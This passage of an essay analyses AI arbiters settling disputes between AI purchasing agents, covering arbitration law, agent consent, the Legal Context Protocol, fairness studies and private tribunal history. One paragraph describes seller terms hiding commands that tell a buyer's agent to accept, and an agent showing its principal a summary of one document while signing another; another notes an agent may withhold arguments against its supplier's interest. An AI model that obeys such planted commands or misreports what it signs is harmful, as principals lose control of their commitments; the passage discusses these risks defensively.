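Renaming the procedure doesn't always change how a court sees it. Delaware's courts, for example, distinguish an expert who settles a limited factual question from an arbitrator who decides a whole legal claim. Counting duplicates fits the expert's role. Deciding what "clean" meant, whether the data company broke the contract and how much it owes in damages looks much more like arbitration. A court might apply arbitration law to that decision or refuse to treat the AI's answer as final.

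The retailer would also be unable to use the New York Convention to enforce the decision abroad. If the data company refused to pay the $50,000, the retailer would have to sue it in Canada for breach of contract, or win a judgment at home and ask a Canadian court to recognise it. No treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members as the Convention.

Both companies would also lose protections. Arbitration law generally gives each side the right to present its case and to challenge a biased arbitrator. In an expert determination, the companies mostly have only the rights their contract gives them. English courts will generally uphold an expert's mistaken answer if the expert did what the contract required. Once the escrow has paid out, the loser has to start a lawsuit to get its money back.

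A platform that writes the contract therefore has a reason to avoid the word "arbitration". Its decisions would still take effect through the escrow, but most of the rules that let a court review how it made them would not apply.

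## Have the parties agreed, and do they get a fair hearing?

A platform can decide the dispute over the records only because both companies agreed to its procedure, whether or not it is called arbitration. Nobody at the retailer read the terms, which its agent accepted in the second before the payment. The same agent may later argue the case with no person present. The agent's acceptance probably still binds the retailer, but it is less certain that the retailer had a real choice of arbiter or will get a fair hearing.

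### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

American law settled part of the question of agreement before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. E-SIGN, a federal statute, bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding deals for their users.

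In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which applies the same principle to international trade. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

These laws prevent the retailer from escaping the contract just because a machine made it, but they don't settle what the retailer agreed to. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes how a buyer who uses an agent consents in several steps over time. The retailer might have picked its agent in January, set a budget in March and bought the records in June, without ever seeing the seller's terms.

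If the agent paid $60 against a limit of $50, courts would probably apply agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The agent had no actual authority to spend that much. Apparent authority could still bind the retailer if the retailer's own conduct gave the data company good reason to believe the agent could spend $60. That argument would fail if the data company had received a signed mandate showing the $50 limit. Similarly, under the UNCITRAL model law, the data company could not rely on an action by the agent that the retailer had no reason to expect, if the data company knew or should have known this.

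The retailer could also bind itself afterwards through ratification, for instance by keeping the records and using them once it knew the price. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, considers a manufacturer whose misconfigured purchasing agent makes 12,000 deals over one weekend. The terms oblige the manufacturer to cover claims against its suppliers, even when the suppliers are at fault. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack argues that the company has now ratified most of the deals, although no human read the clause.

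Ratification generally requires a principal to know the important facts, and the manufacturer's lawyers would say it didn't know about a clause in a log nobody opened. A supplier would reply that a company can't avoid knowing its contracts by having software read them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) found that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems.

Individuals have some extra protection that companies lack. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that section 10(2) of UETA lets a customer reverse a mistaken purchase if the program offered no way to prevent or correct the error. A provider that adds a review screen can therefore argue that a customer who ignored it accepted the deal. The section covers mistakes a person makes in dealing with someone else's program, so it may not help when the person's own agent makes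 the mistake.

An agent with authority to buy data can normally accept a seller's ordinary terms, and a court might count an arbitration clause among them. In the United States, a court, not the arbitrator, normally decides whether the parties ever agreed to arbitrate, including whether the signer had authority to sign. With escrow, the arbiter rules and the money is paid out before any court considers that question, so the retailer has to sue afterward to argue that it never accepted the arbiter.

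### Is an unread clause real consent?

Courts faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because people don't read standard terms either. Lawyers call a take-it-or-leave-it contract a contract of adhesion. American and European courts treat arbitration clauses in such contracts very differently, as two cases about mobile phones show.

Vincent and Liza Concepcion took an AT&T plan advertised as including free phones, and AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on the phones. Their contract required disputes to go to arbitration and barred them from joining other customers in a class action. California's courts often refused to enforce such bans in consumer contracts, because hardly anyone pursues such a small claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that rule. The majority noted that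 AT&T's clause was generous, because a customer who won more in arbitration than AT&T's last settlement offer would get at least $7,500. The dissenters doubted that any lawyer would represent a customer with a $30 claim.

In Spain, Elisa María Mostaza Claro lost an arbitration against her phone company and only then challenged the arbitration clause in court. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must annul such an award if the clause was unfair, even though the consumer had not objected during the arbitration. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms frees consumers from terms they didn't negotiate if, contrary to good faith, those terms create a significant imbalance against them. Its list of potentially unfair terms includes some clauses that force consumers into arbitration.

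Defenders of standard terms point out that nobody negotiates the delivery or warranty clauses either, and trade would stop if people had to discuss each one. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that a customer who signs a form agrees specifically to a few terms, such as the price, and gives blanket assent to the rest as long as they are not unreasonable. On that view, an arbitration clause needs no special treatment. Critics answer that an arbitration clause is different because it determines who will judge whether all the other clauses are reasonable. The critics have the better argument where every seller uses the same arbiter, since a buyer who objects to that arbiter can't find a seller who uses another.

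The EU directive wouldn't help the retailer, because it protects only consumers. A person whose agent buys concert tickets could rely on it, though a dispute over disclosure might come first. Retailers usually have to tell consumers about cancellation rights and returns, and Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* finds it unclear whether telling the agent is enough.

Agents weaken the excuse that nobody can be expected to read the terms. An agent can read every clause before paying and refuse a seller that names an unsuitable arbiter, but only if it finds the terms and its principal has told it what to refuse.

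### How the Legal Context Protocol records the terms

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an open standard for finding and preserving the terms of agents' deals. The AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched it on 24 June 2026 with contributors including Google, IBM and Circle. Suppose the data company had adopted it before selling the 10,000 records:

1. The data company puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file links to its terms.
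2. The retailer's agent downloads the terms and computes their hash. It compares the result with the hash that the seller has quoted and stops if they differ.
3. The hash travels with the payment. In an x402 purchase, as the Legal Context Protocol documentation describes, the server includes it in the request for payment and repeats it in the confirmation. The agent saves a copy of the terms.
4. If the companies later disagree about the terms, either can compute the hash of its saved copy and compare it with the one recorded with the payment.

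This would stop the data company from rewriting its terms after the complaint to define "clean" as "correctly formatted". The saved copy is needed because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

Much of this is optional. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a seller complies if it publishes the link alone. The protocol has four levels, each of which adds to the record:

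| Level | What the seller adds | What the record can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms | Where the terms were | Whether they have changed since |
| 2 | A hash | Which document the seller offered | Whether the buyer accepted it |
| 3 | A demand for a signature | That the buyer's key signed that document | Whether the principal had authorised the agent |
| 4 | A dispute clause, a place of jurisdiction and contacts | Which procedure the parties named | Whether a court will enforce it |

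The Legal Context Protocol's documents differ on what a purchase at the first level shows. The *Examples* page treats going ahead with a purchase after finding the terms as "affirmative consent". *Appendix E* is more careful, acknowledging that no binding court decision establishes whether an agent's purchase at this level commits its principal, and that consumer law can override the terms in any case.

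The protocol doesn't record whether the principal authorised the purchase. The Legal Context Protocol's *Relationship to Authorization Protocols* leaves that to systems such as AP2. The protocol also doesn't settle whether a contract is valid. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that it "does not make an agreement enforceable". In the retailer's case, it would prove that the contract promised "clean" records without defining the word.

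The Legal Context Protocol's more useful contribution to consent may be the buyer policy, a set of limits that a principal fixes in advance. Its *Appendix A* follows a company that lets its agent sign commitments on its own only if they are below $10,000. When a seller asks for $25,000 a year, the agent has to wait for a person to read the terms and approve them. The company also lists the arbitration rules it will accept for its most important contracts. A principal who does this chooses an arbiter more deliberately than most people who click "I agree". But many principals will presumably keep whatever policy their agent came with, so the agent's maker will have chosen for them.

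Sellers can also write terms to exploit an agent that reads them. The Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* warns of documents that contain hidden commands to accept, and of harsh clauses under familiar headings. An agent might also show its principal a summary and then sign a different document. The recommended defence is to have ordinary code check the jurisdiction, dispute procedure and price against the buyer's policy, so that persuasive wording can't affect the result. But these checks would miss a harsh clause outside those fields, such as the one in McCormack's example.

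Sellers may not bother to include their terms. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that may hold investments in some of the projects it covers, notes that no one penalises sellers for leaving them out, and that including them helps only if there is a dispute, which is rare. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run some of the largest payment protocols for agents, were not founding contributors and could add the same function to their own systems.

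The AAA has an interest here too, because the sample seller names its rules and developers often copy examples. However, the protocol doesn't require a dispute clause, and the sample buyer accepts the rules of two rival bodies as well as the AAA's.

### Will courts make the rules instead?

McCormack and David Hoffman, a contracts professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue for building something like LCP in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. The law of online shopping developed around a person who saw a notice and clicked a button, and agents remove that person. When agents' deals go wrong, judges will still apply the old doctrines, one case at a time. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, McCormack and Hoffman expect the results to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable, and doubt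 that ordinary market evolution will fix the problem first. They want the companies that build agent commerce to design its legal infrastructure together before the lawsuits begin.

They are probably right that the market won't do this unprompted, for the reason Four Pillars gives. But they may undervalue one advantage of slow, case-by-case law, which is that a court has to hear the person who lost money. The contributors the AAA named at the launch are technology, payment, identity and blockchain companies, with no consumer group among them. McCormack calls the AAA a credible neutral because it has no commercial stake in the volume of transactions, but it does earn fees from disputes and, McCormack says, is preparing for the ones that agents will cause.

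Courts may also see fewer of these cases than the paper's title suggests. McCormack and Hoffman's interview with Consumer Finance Monitor mentions possible class actions over one error repeated in thousands or millions of transactions. Since *Concepcion*, an American company can usually prevent such class actions with an arbitration clause. Thousands of customers with the same $30 complaint would then each have to bring it separately, and an AI arbiter is one of the few ways to hear them all at a tolerable cost. The arbiter, not a judge, would then decide what consent means when an agent clicks to accept terms.

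### Do people think an AI judge is fair?

Psychologists have long found that people accept losing more readily when they had a chance to be heard, and that they obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether this holds when the judge is a machine.

In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one short story in which a man called John Smith lost his case. In one story he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the seller's terms required arbitration. In the others he sought bail or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John could present his case in person and whether anyone could trace how each factor had affected the result. When the algorithm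 decided, presenting his case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Readers rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, all three stories | Effect on rating, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
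| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is traceable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing raised the algorithm's fairness rating about as much as the human's. In the larger experiment, a hearing and a traceable decision together offset the algorithm's lower rating, so people thought an algorithm with both was about as fair as a human with neither.

The story affected readers' ratings more than the judge did. When a human decided, readers rated the camera arbitration 3.6, the bail hearing 4.6 and the sentencing 5.0. The stories differ in too many ways to attribute the lower rating to arbitration itself, but readers evidently didn't think a human arbitrator guaranteed fairness.

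Chen and colleagues also estimated why the algorithm scored lower. The belief that it was less accurate explained more than a quarter of the gap, as did the belief that it was less thorough. The feeling that John had less of a voice explained 2%. These estimates depend on untestable assumptions, but they suggest that proof of an AI arbiter's accuracy would reassure people more than a sympathetic manner would.

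These readers had nothing at stake in the story and had never used a modern chatbot. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) instead used a game in which players who broke a rule faced a real penalty. Players considered human and algorithmic punishment about equally fair, unless a human chose a milder penalty, which they considered fairer. Those who had broken the rule badly preferred the algorithm when they didn't know how harsh the penalty would be.

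Giving reasons also helps. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that explanations tailored to the individual case largely closed the fairness gap between human and automated government decisions. But a language model can write such explanations as easily for a bad decision as for a good one.

The same problem affects human review. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Adding a human who had the final word eliminated the overall gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions, even when that human barely looked at the algorithm's recommendation. Among Black liberal participants, it closed only part of the gap. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. *AI, Human,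 and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 264 people, likewise found that participants rated joint human and AI decisions roughly as fair as human ones. An arbitrator's signature on an AI draft, as in the AAA's service, will therefore reassure most people whether or not the arbitrator reviewed it.

The American Arbitration Association published a survey conducted with Jus Mundi, a legal research company that also sells AI tools. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so this difference doesn't show that use creates trust, although the title implies it does. The survey covered professionals, not the people whose cases an AI might decide.

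### A hearing that only software attends

The retailer's agent will not feel insulted if the arbiter ignores it, so one traditional reason for a hearing seems not to apply. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, values hearings because they treat people with respect, as beings with their own view of how a rule applies to them. An agent has no claim to that respect, and escrow removes the practical worry that a resentful loser won't pay.

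The other reason for a hearing is to give the arbiter what it needs to decide correctly, and this reason applies to software as much as to people. If the arbiter plans to read "clean" as a promise about formatting, the retailer's agent should have a chance to show that the data company's advertisement promised "no repeats".

But an agent can only present what it knows. Perhaps a manager at the retailer told the data company's salesperson by phone that the shop couldn't list a product twice. That call might decide the case, but no log contains it. If the agents file, argue and receive a ruling within a few seconds, the manager may first learn of the dispute from an account statement.

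Respect matters again here because the $40 belongs to people, not to the agent. A principal who chose to leave small disputes to software, and could have stepped in, has little to complain about. Someone who never knew that a dispute existed has not had a hearing in any ordinary sense, however many messages the two agents exchanged. This objection is stronger for a person whose agent lost $900 in a dispute over a holiday than for a company that makes 10,000 purchases a week and expects to lose some disputes.

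Unequal agents also make a fair hearing harder. Rich parties have always been able to hire better lawyers, but few people hired a lawyer for a $40 dispute. If a large seller's agent runs on the best available model and a buyer's runs on a free one, the seller gains an advantage in disputes where both sides used to write their own complaints.

### Who else does the arbiter's maker work for?

A human arbitrator has to disclose business ties to the parties. In 1968 the US Supreme Court threw out an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed roughly $12,000 in consulting fees that one side had paid him over several years, although nobody accused him of actual bias.

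Suppose the arbiter in the retailer's case and the data company's agent both run on one developer's model. The developer earns money each time the data company's agent works, and it would lose business if its agents kept losing disputes. That is a closer tie than the consulting fees. Separately, the model may also favor text it wrote itself. The financial tie may be hard to avoid, because only a handful of companies supply the leading models. Even if both sides used the same developer's agents, the developer would still have an interest in any ruling on whether developers should pay for their agents' mistakes.

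The retailer's own agent has a similar conflict. Its best argument may be that the data company broke the contract, but the agent may also have been careless to leave "clean" undefined. The agent's supplier does not want the agent to argue this, because the retailer could use the argument to claim its money back from the supplier.

Large sellers have another advantage: they use arbiters often enough to compare them. Suppose a seller has 20,000 disputes, takes half to each of two arbiters, and wins 50% before the first and 53% before the second. Luck alone would typically produce a difference of less than one percentage point, so the seller can be confident that the second arbiter suits it better. A buyer with five disputes before each arbiter would typically see a difference of about 32 points through luck, and so couldn't tell which arbiter suited it better. If the seller then took all 20,000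 cases to the second arbiter, it would win about 600 more than it would before the first. At $40 a dispute, that is $24,000, or $1.20 from the average buyer. An arbiter's maker that wanted the seller's business would also know to favor sellers.

This has happened with human arbitrators. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, then a leading American provider of consumer arbitration, for hiding its financial ties to the debt collection industry, whose cases it was deciding. Within a week the company agreed to stop taking consumer cases, though it continued to decide domain name disputes.

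Agents could reduce this imbalance. A company that supplies agents to a million buyers takes part in as many disputes as any seller, so it could compare arbiters' records and steer its customers away from a biased one. Small buyers have never had that help in arbitration. This would work only if arbiters published their results and the company had no arbiter of its own to promote.

### Access and speed against accountability

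One argument for accepting an AI arbiter despite these problems is that the alternative is worse. Without one, a $40 complaint usually gets whatever refund the data company chooses to give, so even a brief hearing before a machine is an improvement. A fast ruling can also prevent further losses. If the arbiter rules on Tuesday's duplicates the same day, it could stop the retailer's agent from buying another faulty batch on Wednesday.

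The argument from accountability is that someone should have to answer for a judgment. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) shares Letters Blogatory's view that American courts can't enforce awards made entirely by AI. Evans proposes legislation that would let courts enforce such awards, with requirements for informed consent, explanations, measures against bias, accountability and meaningful review by judges.

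Human arbitrators are less accountable than this argument tends to assume. American law generally protects them from lawsuits over their decisions, and courts leave most of their errors uncorrected. They are restrained because they work under their own names and have reputations to protect, must disclose conflicts of interest, and know that a court may annul an award after an unfair hearing. The same restraints could apply to an AI arbiter if its maker identified the model, disclosed its customers and investors, and kept the procedure within arbitration law. None of them apply to a platform that hides the model and avoids the word "arbitration".

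Access is the stronger argument when the dispute is over a $40 sale between two companies that could each have gone elsewhere, and a fast, imperfect arbiter is better than none. The access argument is much weaker for a consumer who had to accept the arbiter to buy anything, or for a trader whose livelihood depends on hundreds of small rulings. Both need an arbiter whose maker is not also working for the other side, and somebody to complain to if it is.

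## How could a private AI arbiter gain the power of a court or regulator?

A private AI arbiter could gain court-like power without anyone planning it. An arbiter that settles one $40 dispute between two willing companies has very little power, but the same system could gain a great deal as marketplaces adopt it, sellers adapt to its rulings and losers find that nobody else will hear them. An arbiter could come to meet each of the five tests for court-like power through a mechanism of this kind. Historians of private tribunals have found most of these mechanisms among film distributors, dressmakers and diamond dealers, but for AI arbiters they are still largely predictions.

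Some builders want to run something like a court. GenLayer advertises a "synthetic jurisdiction" and a "digital court", and calls its validators "decentralized judges". In DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, Riudor describes a "court of the internet" whose ultimate goal is to replace "emotionally biased human decision-making". Although this is marketing, and GenLayer elsewhere denies being a sovereign court, a company with this ambition is unlikely to resist gaining more power through the market.

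### Deciding cases and making rules

A court has the power to decide a particular case finally, while a regulator has the power to set in advance how people must behave. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Prentis v. Atlantic Coast Line Co.* (1908), a dispute over railroad rates in Virginia, where the state had given one commission the powers of both a court and a rule-maker. The Court held that a judicial inquiry enforces liabilities based on past or present facts under existing law, while legislation makes new rules for the future. It therefore treated setting a rate as legislative, whatever kind of body did it.

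The same reasoning applies to an AI arbiter, which acts as a judge when it orders the data company to refund $4.80 for the duplicates. If every data seller then removes duplicates because it expects similar orders, the arbiter has had the effect of a regulator, even though each ruling concerned a single past sale.

Compulsory use, instant enforcement and a lack of review mainly add to an arbiter's judicial power, while uniform rulings and shared blacklists mainly add to its regulatory power. An arbiter with both kinds of power would be the most worrying, because the company that made a rule would also decide who had broken it.

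### One arbiter as a condition of trading

Consent to arbitration can become a formality, as it did for American cinemas in the 1920s. No distributor made enough films to fill an average cinema's schedule, so each cinema had to deal with several. Ten distributors, which controlled 60% of the business, agreed to supply films only under a standard contract that sent every dispute to arbitration. If a cinema refused to arbitrate a dispute with one distributor, or ignored the award, every distributor it had a contract with had to demand a deposit and stop supplying films if the cinema didn't pay it within seven days.

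Each arbitration board had three members from the distributors' side and three cinema owners. But the government told the court that, at a typical board, distributors had filed over 94% of the claims and won almost all of them, while cinemas won only a little over half of theirs. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation et al. v. United States* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the scheme broke antitrust law. The judges wrote that arbitration might suit the film industry, but competitors could not use it as cover for suppressing competition.

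An AI arbiter could also become compulsory more gradually. A payment company might first make one the default in its escrow template, and most sellers would keep it. Buyers' agents might then start to avoid sellers that had removed it, because its absence would look risky. Once those sellers had lost enough business, a marketplace could require the arbiter for all listings, and few would object. Each step would be reasonable by itself, but the data company would end up with no more choice than the cinemas had.

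So far, no large payment system for agents requires them to use a particular AI arbiter. The x402 payment protocol leaves the choice of arbiter open, and Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reported that at least two standards were competing to become the default for payments between machines. But a few companies could change this quickly. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) noted in August that an industry body governed x402 while the US government had issued no rules of its own. Four Pillars thinks the success of the Legal Context Protocol, the standard for recording terms, depends on whether it becomes a default in the major payment protocols and the software that runs agents. An AI arbiter would also need the companies behind those protocols and that software to adopt it as a default.

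GenLayer's Internet Court has some of that support. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), the court's 27 founding companies include the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, and the wallet MetaMask also backs it. Its backers want to combine payments, escrow and dispute resolution in one framework. If marketplaces adopted all of it, a trader who wanted the payment system would also get the arbiter.

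The film ruling might not prevent this, because it concerned ten competitors who had agreed to act together. If a single dominant marketplace chose an arbiter by itself, a seller would need a different legal argument.

### Enforcement before a court sees the case

Escrow pays the winner at once, so a judge sees the ruling only if the loser sues, and a loser won't sue over $40. Guillaume and Riva (2023) note that the cost and difficulty of suing abroad had already led e-commerce platforms to develop online dispute resolution. COIN360 reports that GenLayer had not confirmed whether Internet Court's rulings would be legally binding, but this hardly matters for money already in an escrow the arbiter controls.

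An arbiter can also use reputation to enforce awards of money outside the escrow. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how the New York Diamond Dealers Club enforced its arbitrators' awards. The club officially kept a case secret if the loser paid, but if the loser hadn't complied within ten working days, it posted the dealer's picture in its rooms and informed every other diamond exchange in a worldwide federation of twenty. A dealer whom nobody trusted could hardly trade, so winners rarely needed a court's help.

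The club exposed dealers for defying a ruling, not for losing, but an agent's reputation score might fall after any loss. Suppose the data company sells $500,000 of records a year through agents, and one lost dispute lowers its score enough to cost it 1% of those sales. Losing a $4.80 dispute would then cost it $5,000 in sales, more than a thousand times the refund. The company would be wise to give refunds for many complaints it could have won. Buyers' agents might discover this and threaten to complain whenever they wanted a discount, so the arbiter would affect the price of deals it never examined.

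No one seems to have measured how much losing a dispute harms an agent's principal. The harm would be small if buyers' agents looked at the reasons for a low score, or if scores ignored losses in reasonable disagreements.

### How 300,000 rulings become a rule

Suppose one AI arbiter decides 10 million disputes a year, and 3% of them, or 300,000, depend on whether a dataset sold as "clean" can contain duplicates. Suppose 60% of human arbitrators would say it can't, while 40% would say "clean" describes only the format of each record. If many human arbitrators shared these cases, buyers would win about 180,000 and sellers about 120,000. If a single model decided every case and always interpreted "clean" as ruling out duplicates, buyers would win all 300,000.

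At $4.80 a case, the difference is $576,000 in extra refunds, which is small for a whole market. The effect on undisputed sales could be far larger. If 1% of sales that promise clean data lead to a dispute over what "clean" means, then 300,000 disputes imply 30 million such sales. Sellers would learn what to expect and either remove duplicates before delivery or change their terms to say "correctly formatted, may contain duplicates". The market would then have a rule about duplicates, even though no ruling had cited an earlier one.

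A private tribunal in the American cotton trade has shown on a small scale that decisions can have some continuity without a doctrine of precedent. Its Board of Appeals decides disputes between cotton merchants and textile mills. The board gives its earlier decisions no formal authority, and in 1955 it wrote that they did not bind it. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) found that its decisions had some continuity anyway because the same people kept serving. From 1978 to 1996, one merchant representative sat in 17 of the 27 cases, and one mill representative sat in 15. An AI arbiter could have this kind of continuity on a much larger scale, because a single model could decide all 10 million cases.

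A model may not be so consistent, because models sometimes reverse themselves on close questions like what counts as "clean". But a platform that took the majority result of several runs would make the rule more consistent, and some developers may store precedents on purpose. Σynthetix Nomos' *Agreements that interpret themselves*, a demonstration built on GenLayer, already stores them, though it lists only four disputes and four precedents.

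Replacing the model could change the rule overnight. If the new model interpreted "clean" as describing only the format, sellers would start winning these cases, of which there are about 820 a day. A retailer that bought its records last week, when "clean" still ruled out duplicates, would lose under a reading introduced after the sale. Sellers that had paid for software to remove duplicates would have wasted their money. The company that runs the arbiter might not know it had changed the rule, because it had no reason to test that word before the update.

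The cotton trade changed its rules much more slowly. Merchants and mills both had to approve an amendment, and in 1952 an official of the merchants' association warned that this usually took at least a couple of years. The delay was frustrating, but it gave traders plenty of warning. GenLayer's design could also slow a change, because the operators of its validators choose their own models and wouldn't all switch on the same day. This protection would be weaker if most operators used the same model and its developer withdrew it.

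A company could also change the rule deliberately. If it instructed its model to treat more than 5% duplicates as a breach, it would be regulating data sellers. Unlike most regulations, the rule would apply to sales already made.

### Too small and too private to review

Courts sometimes correct a bad rule after someone appeals. Here, 300,000 buyers who each lost $4.80 would have lost $1.44 million together, enough to justify a lawsuit. But none of them would sue over $4.80, and in the United States an arbitration clause can usually stop them from suing as a group.

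Companies with the same complaint about an arbiter might not know they share it. If the arbiter keeps its rulings private, a retailer sees one disappointing result and can't tell whether it was a fluke. Short deadlines make this worse. When GenLayer was still a private test network, Riudor told DefiLlama that parties would have 30 minutes to challenge a result on which the validators had not reached consensus. Few companies would have a person review a $40 ruling that quickly, so their agents would have to decide whether to object.

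Diamond arbitration was also secretive. The club's arbitrators announced who had won without making findings of fact or explaining their reasoning. Bernstein calls this a precaution against complaints that they were biased or had relied on bad evidence. New York's courts couldn't review the substance of an award, but they did review the procedure. They annulled one award because of private communications with the arbitrators. In another case, a court sent the dispute to an independent arbitrator because someone had circulated a letter accusing a dealer of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the club's mostly Jewish membership might appear biased.

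Unlike disputes over diamonds, however, disputes over product records are usually too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. An AI arbiter could therefore have final authority over small disputes in practice, even if the law gave every loser a right to appeal.

### Blacklists that reach outsiders

The film distributors also put pressure on people who had never signed their contracts. From 1926, local committees kept a confidential list of cinemas that had changed hands. For ten days, distributors could not sign an ordinary contract with a new owner. After that, they had to demand a deposit of up to $1,000 for each contract unless the new owner took over the old owner's contracts. Someone who had only bought the building might therefore have to pay for films the previous owner had ordered. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against this scheme on the same day it ruled against the distributors'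 compulsory arbitration.

A guild of 176 American dress manufacturers, which sold more than 60% of women's garments in the higher price range, wanted to stop other companies from copying its members' designs. Neither patents nor copyright protected the designs. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, and its own trial and appeal tribunals decided which dresses were copies. It put the names of retailers that wouldn't cooperate on red cards, and no member would sell to them. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because of this threat.

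The Fashion Originators' Guild of America gave its members a right against copying that Congress had not, and it soon regulated unrelated matters such as discounts and the days on which stores could hold sales. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules and ran its own tribunals to punish violations. The Court upheld an order that stopped the guild's boycott.

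A shared blacklist of agents could affect outsiders in similar ways. If the data company lost several disputes and then sold its business, the new owner might inherit its bad score. If marketplaces blocked the software behind the company's agent, a florist who used the same software could be locked out too. The florist would have no ruling to appeal because nobody had brought a case against the florist. Nobody appears to have documented such a list, but public registries like those of ERC-8004 would make one easy to compile.

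Blacklists have a legitimate use. Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, points out that a dishonest diamond dealer can leave the country with stones that no court will find. The threat of being blacklisted makes it safe for dealers to sell to each other on credit. Richman argues that antitrust law should usually allow such blacklists, although an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal can be an illegal boycott. But Richman also warns that industry leaders may use them to punish efficient newcomers or pursue aims unrelated to trade. In 1951, for example, a diamond dealers' club faced an antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War.

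### What has happened and what is prediction

| Mechanism | Power it mainly adds | What people have observed | What is still a prediction for AI arbiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter becomes compulsory | Judicial | Film distributors imposed arbitration on cinemas, and every .com owner must accept the UDRP | A dominant marketplace will require one AI arbiter |
| Escrow and reputation enforce rulings | Judicial, and regulatory if sellers change their conduct to protect a score | Card networks move disputed money without a court, and diamond dealers paid to avoid exposure | A lost dispute will follow an agent from market to market |
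| Rulings are uniform | Regulatory | Long-serving cotton arbitrators gave their decisions continuity without precedent | One model's reading of a vague word will govern a market until an update changes it |
| Nobody reviews the rulings | Judicial | Cost deters people from taking small cross-border claims to court | A repeated error will go unnoticed across thousands of cases |
| Markets share blacklists | Regulatory | Film and fashion companies put pressure on outsiders | Lists of agents will shut out people who had no dispute |

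Most of the other predictions depend on the prediction that use of the arbiter will become compulsory. If dozens of arbiters using different models shared the market, no single interpretation of "clean" would decide 300,000 cases, and a seller with a bad record at one arbiter could trade elsewhere.

### Could the market prevent it?

The simplest answer to a bad reading of "clean" is to stop using the word by itself. A buyer who wants no duplicates can say so in the contract, and a seller who doesn't want to promise that can say so too. Agents could write such a clause into every sale. Cotton traders have this freedom, since the Memphis Cotton Exchange's trading rules contain only two provisions that the parties can't change. On this view, the 300,000 rulings would only create a default that applies when the parties haven't chosen something else. Contract law is full of defaults, and people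 rarely complain that these take away their freedom.

This argument seems right for two companies that can write their own terms. A predictable reading would help them because they would know exactly what to override. The argument is weaker when a marketplace dictates the terms, and it doesn't hold for anyone whose sale took place before a model update. Even with better drafting, the companies would still need an arbiter, since they could still disagree about near-duplicates.

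Competition between arbiters offers another protection. Someone who dislikes an AI arbiter can name another in the next escrow contract, while avoiding a country's courts may require moving abroad. An arbiter known for strange rulings should therefore lose business. However, x402 lets the seller propose the arbiter, so arbiters may compete mostly for sellers' approval.

Switching arbiters may also change less than it appears to. Two arbiters with different names could run on the same model, and even models from different companies tend to share mistakes. A retailer that left one arbiter over its interpretation of "clean" might find that the next one interprets the word the same way.

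### Diamonds and cotton

Merchant tribunals are the best evidence that private judges can govern a trade for decades without turning into courts. When Bernstein studied the diamond club, its 2,000 members had all agreed to arbitrate their disputes with one another. A member who went to court instead could expect a fine or expulsion. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, but only 30 to 40 led to a judgment. Members elected fellow dealers as arbitrators for two-year terms, and the arbitrators relied on trade custom, common sense and some Jewish law. They could also order remedies that a court probably wouldn't. When one dealer falsely accused another of stealing a stone, the arbitrators made the accuser apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

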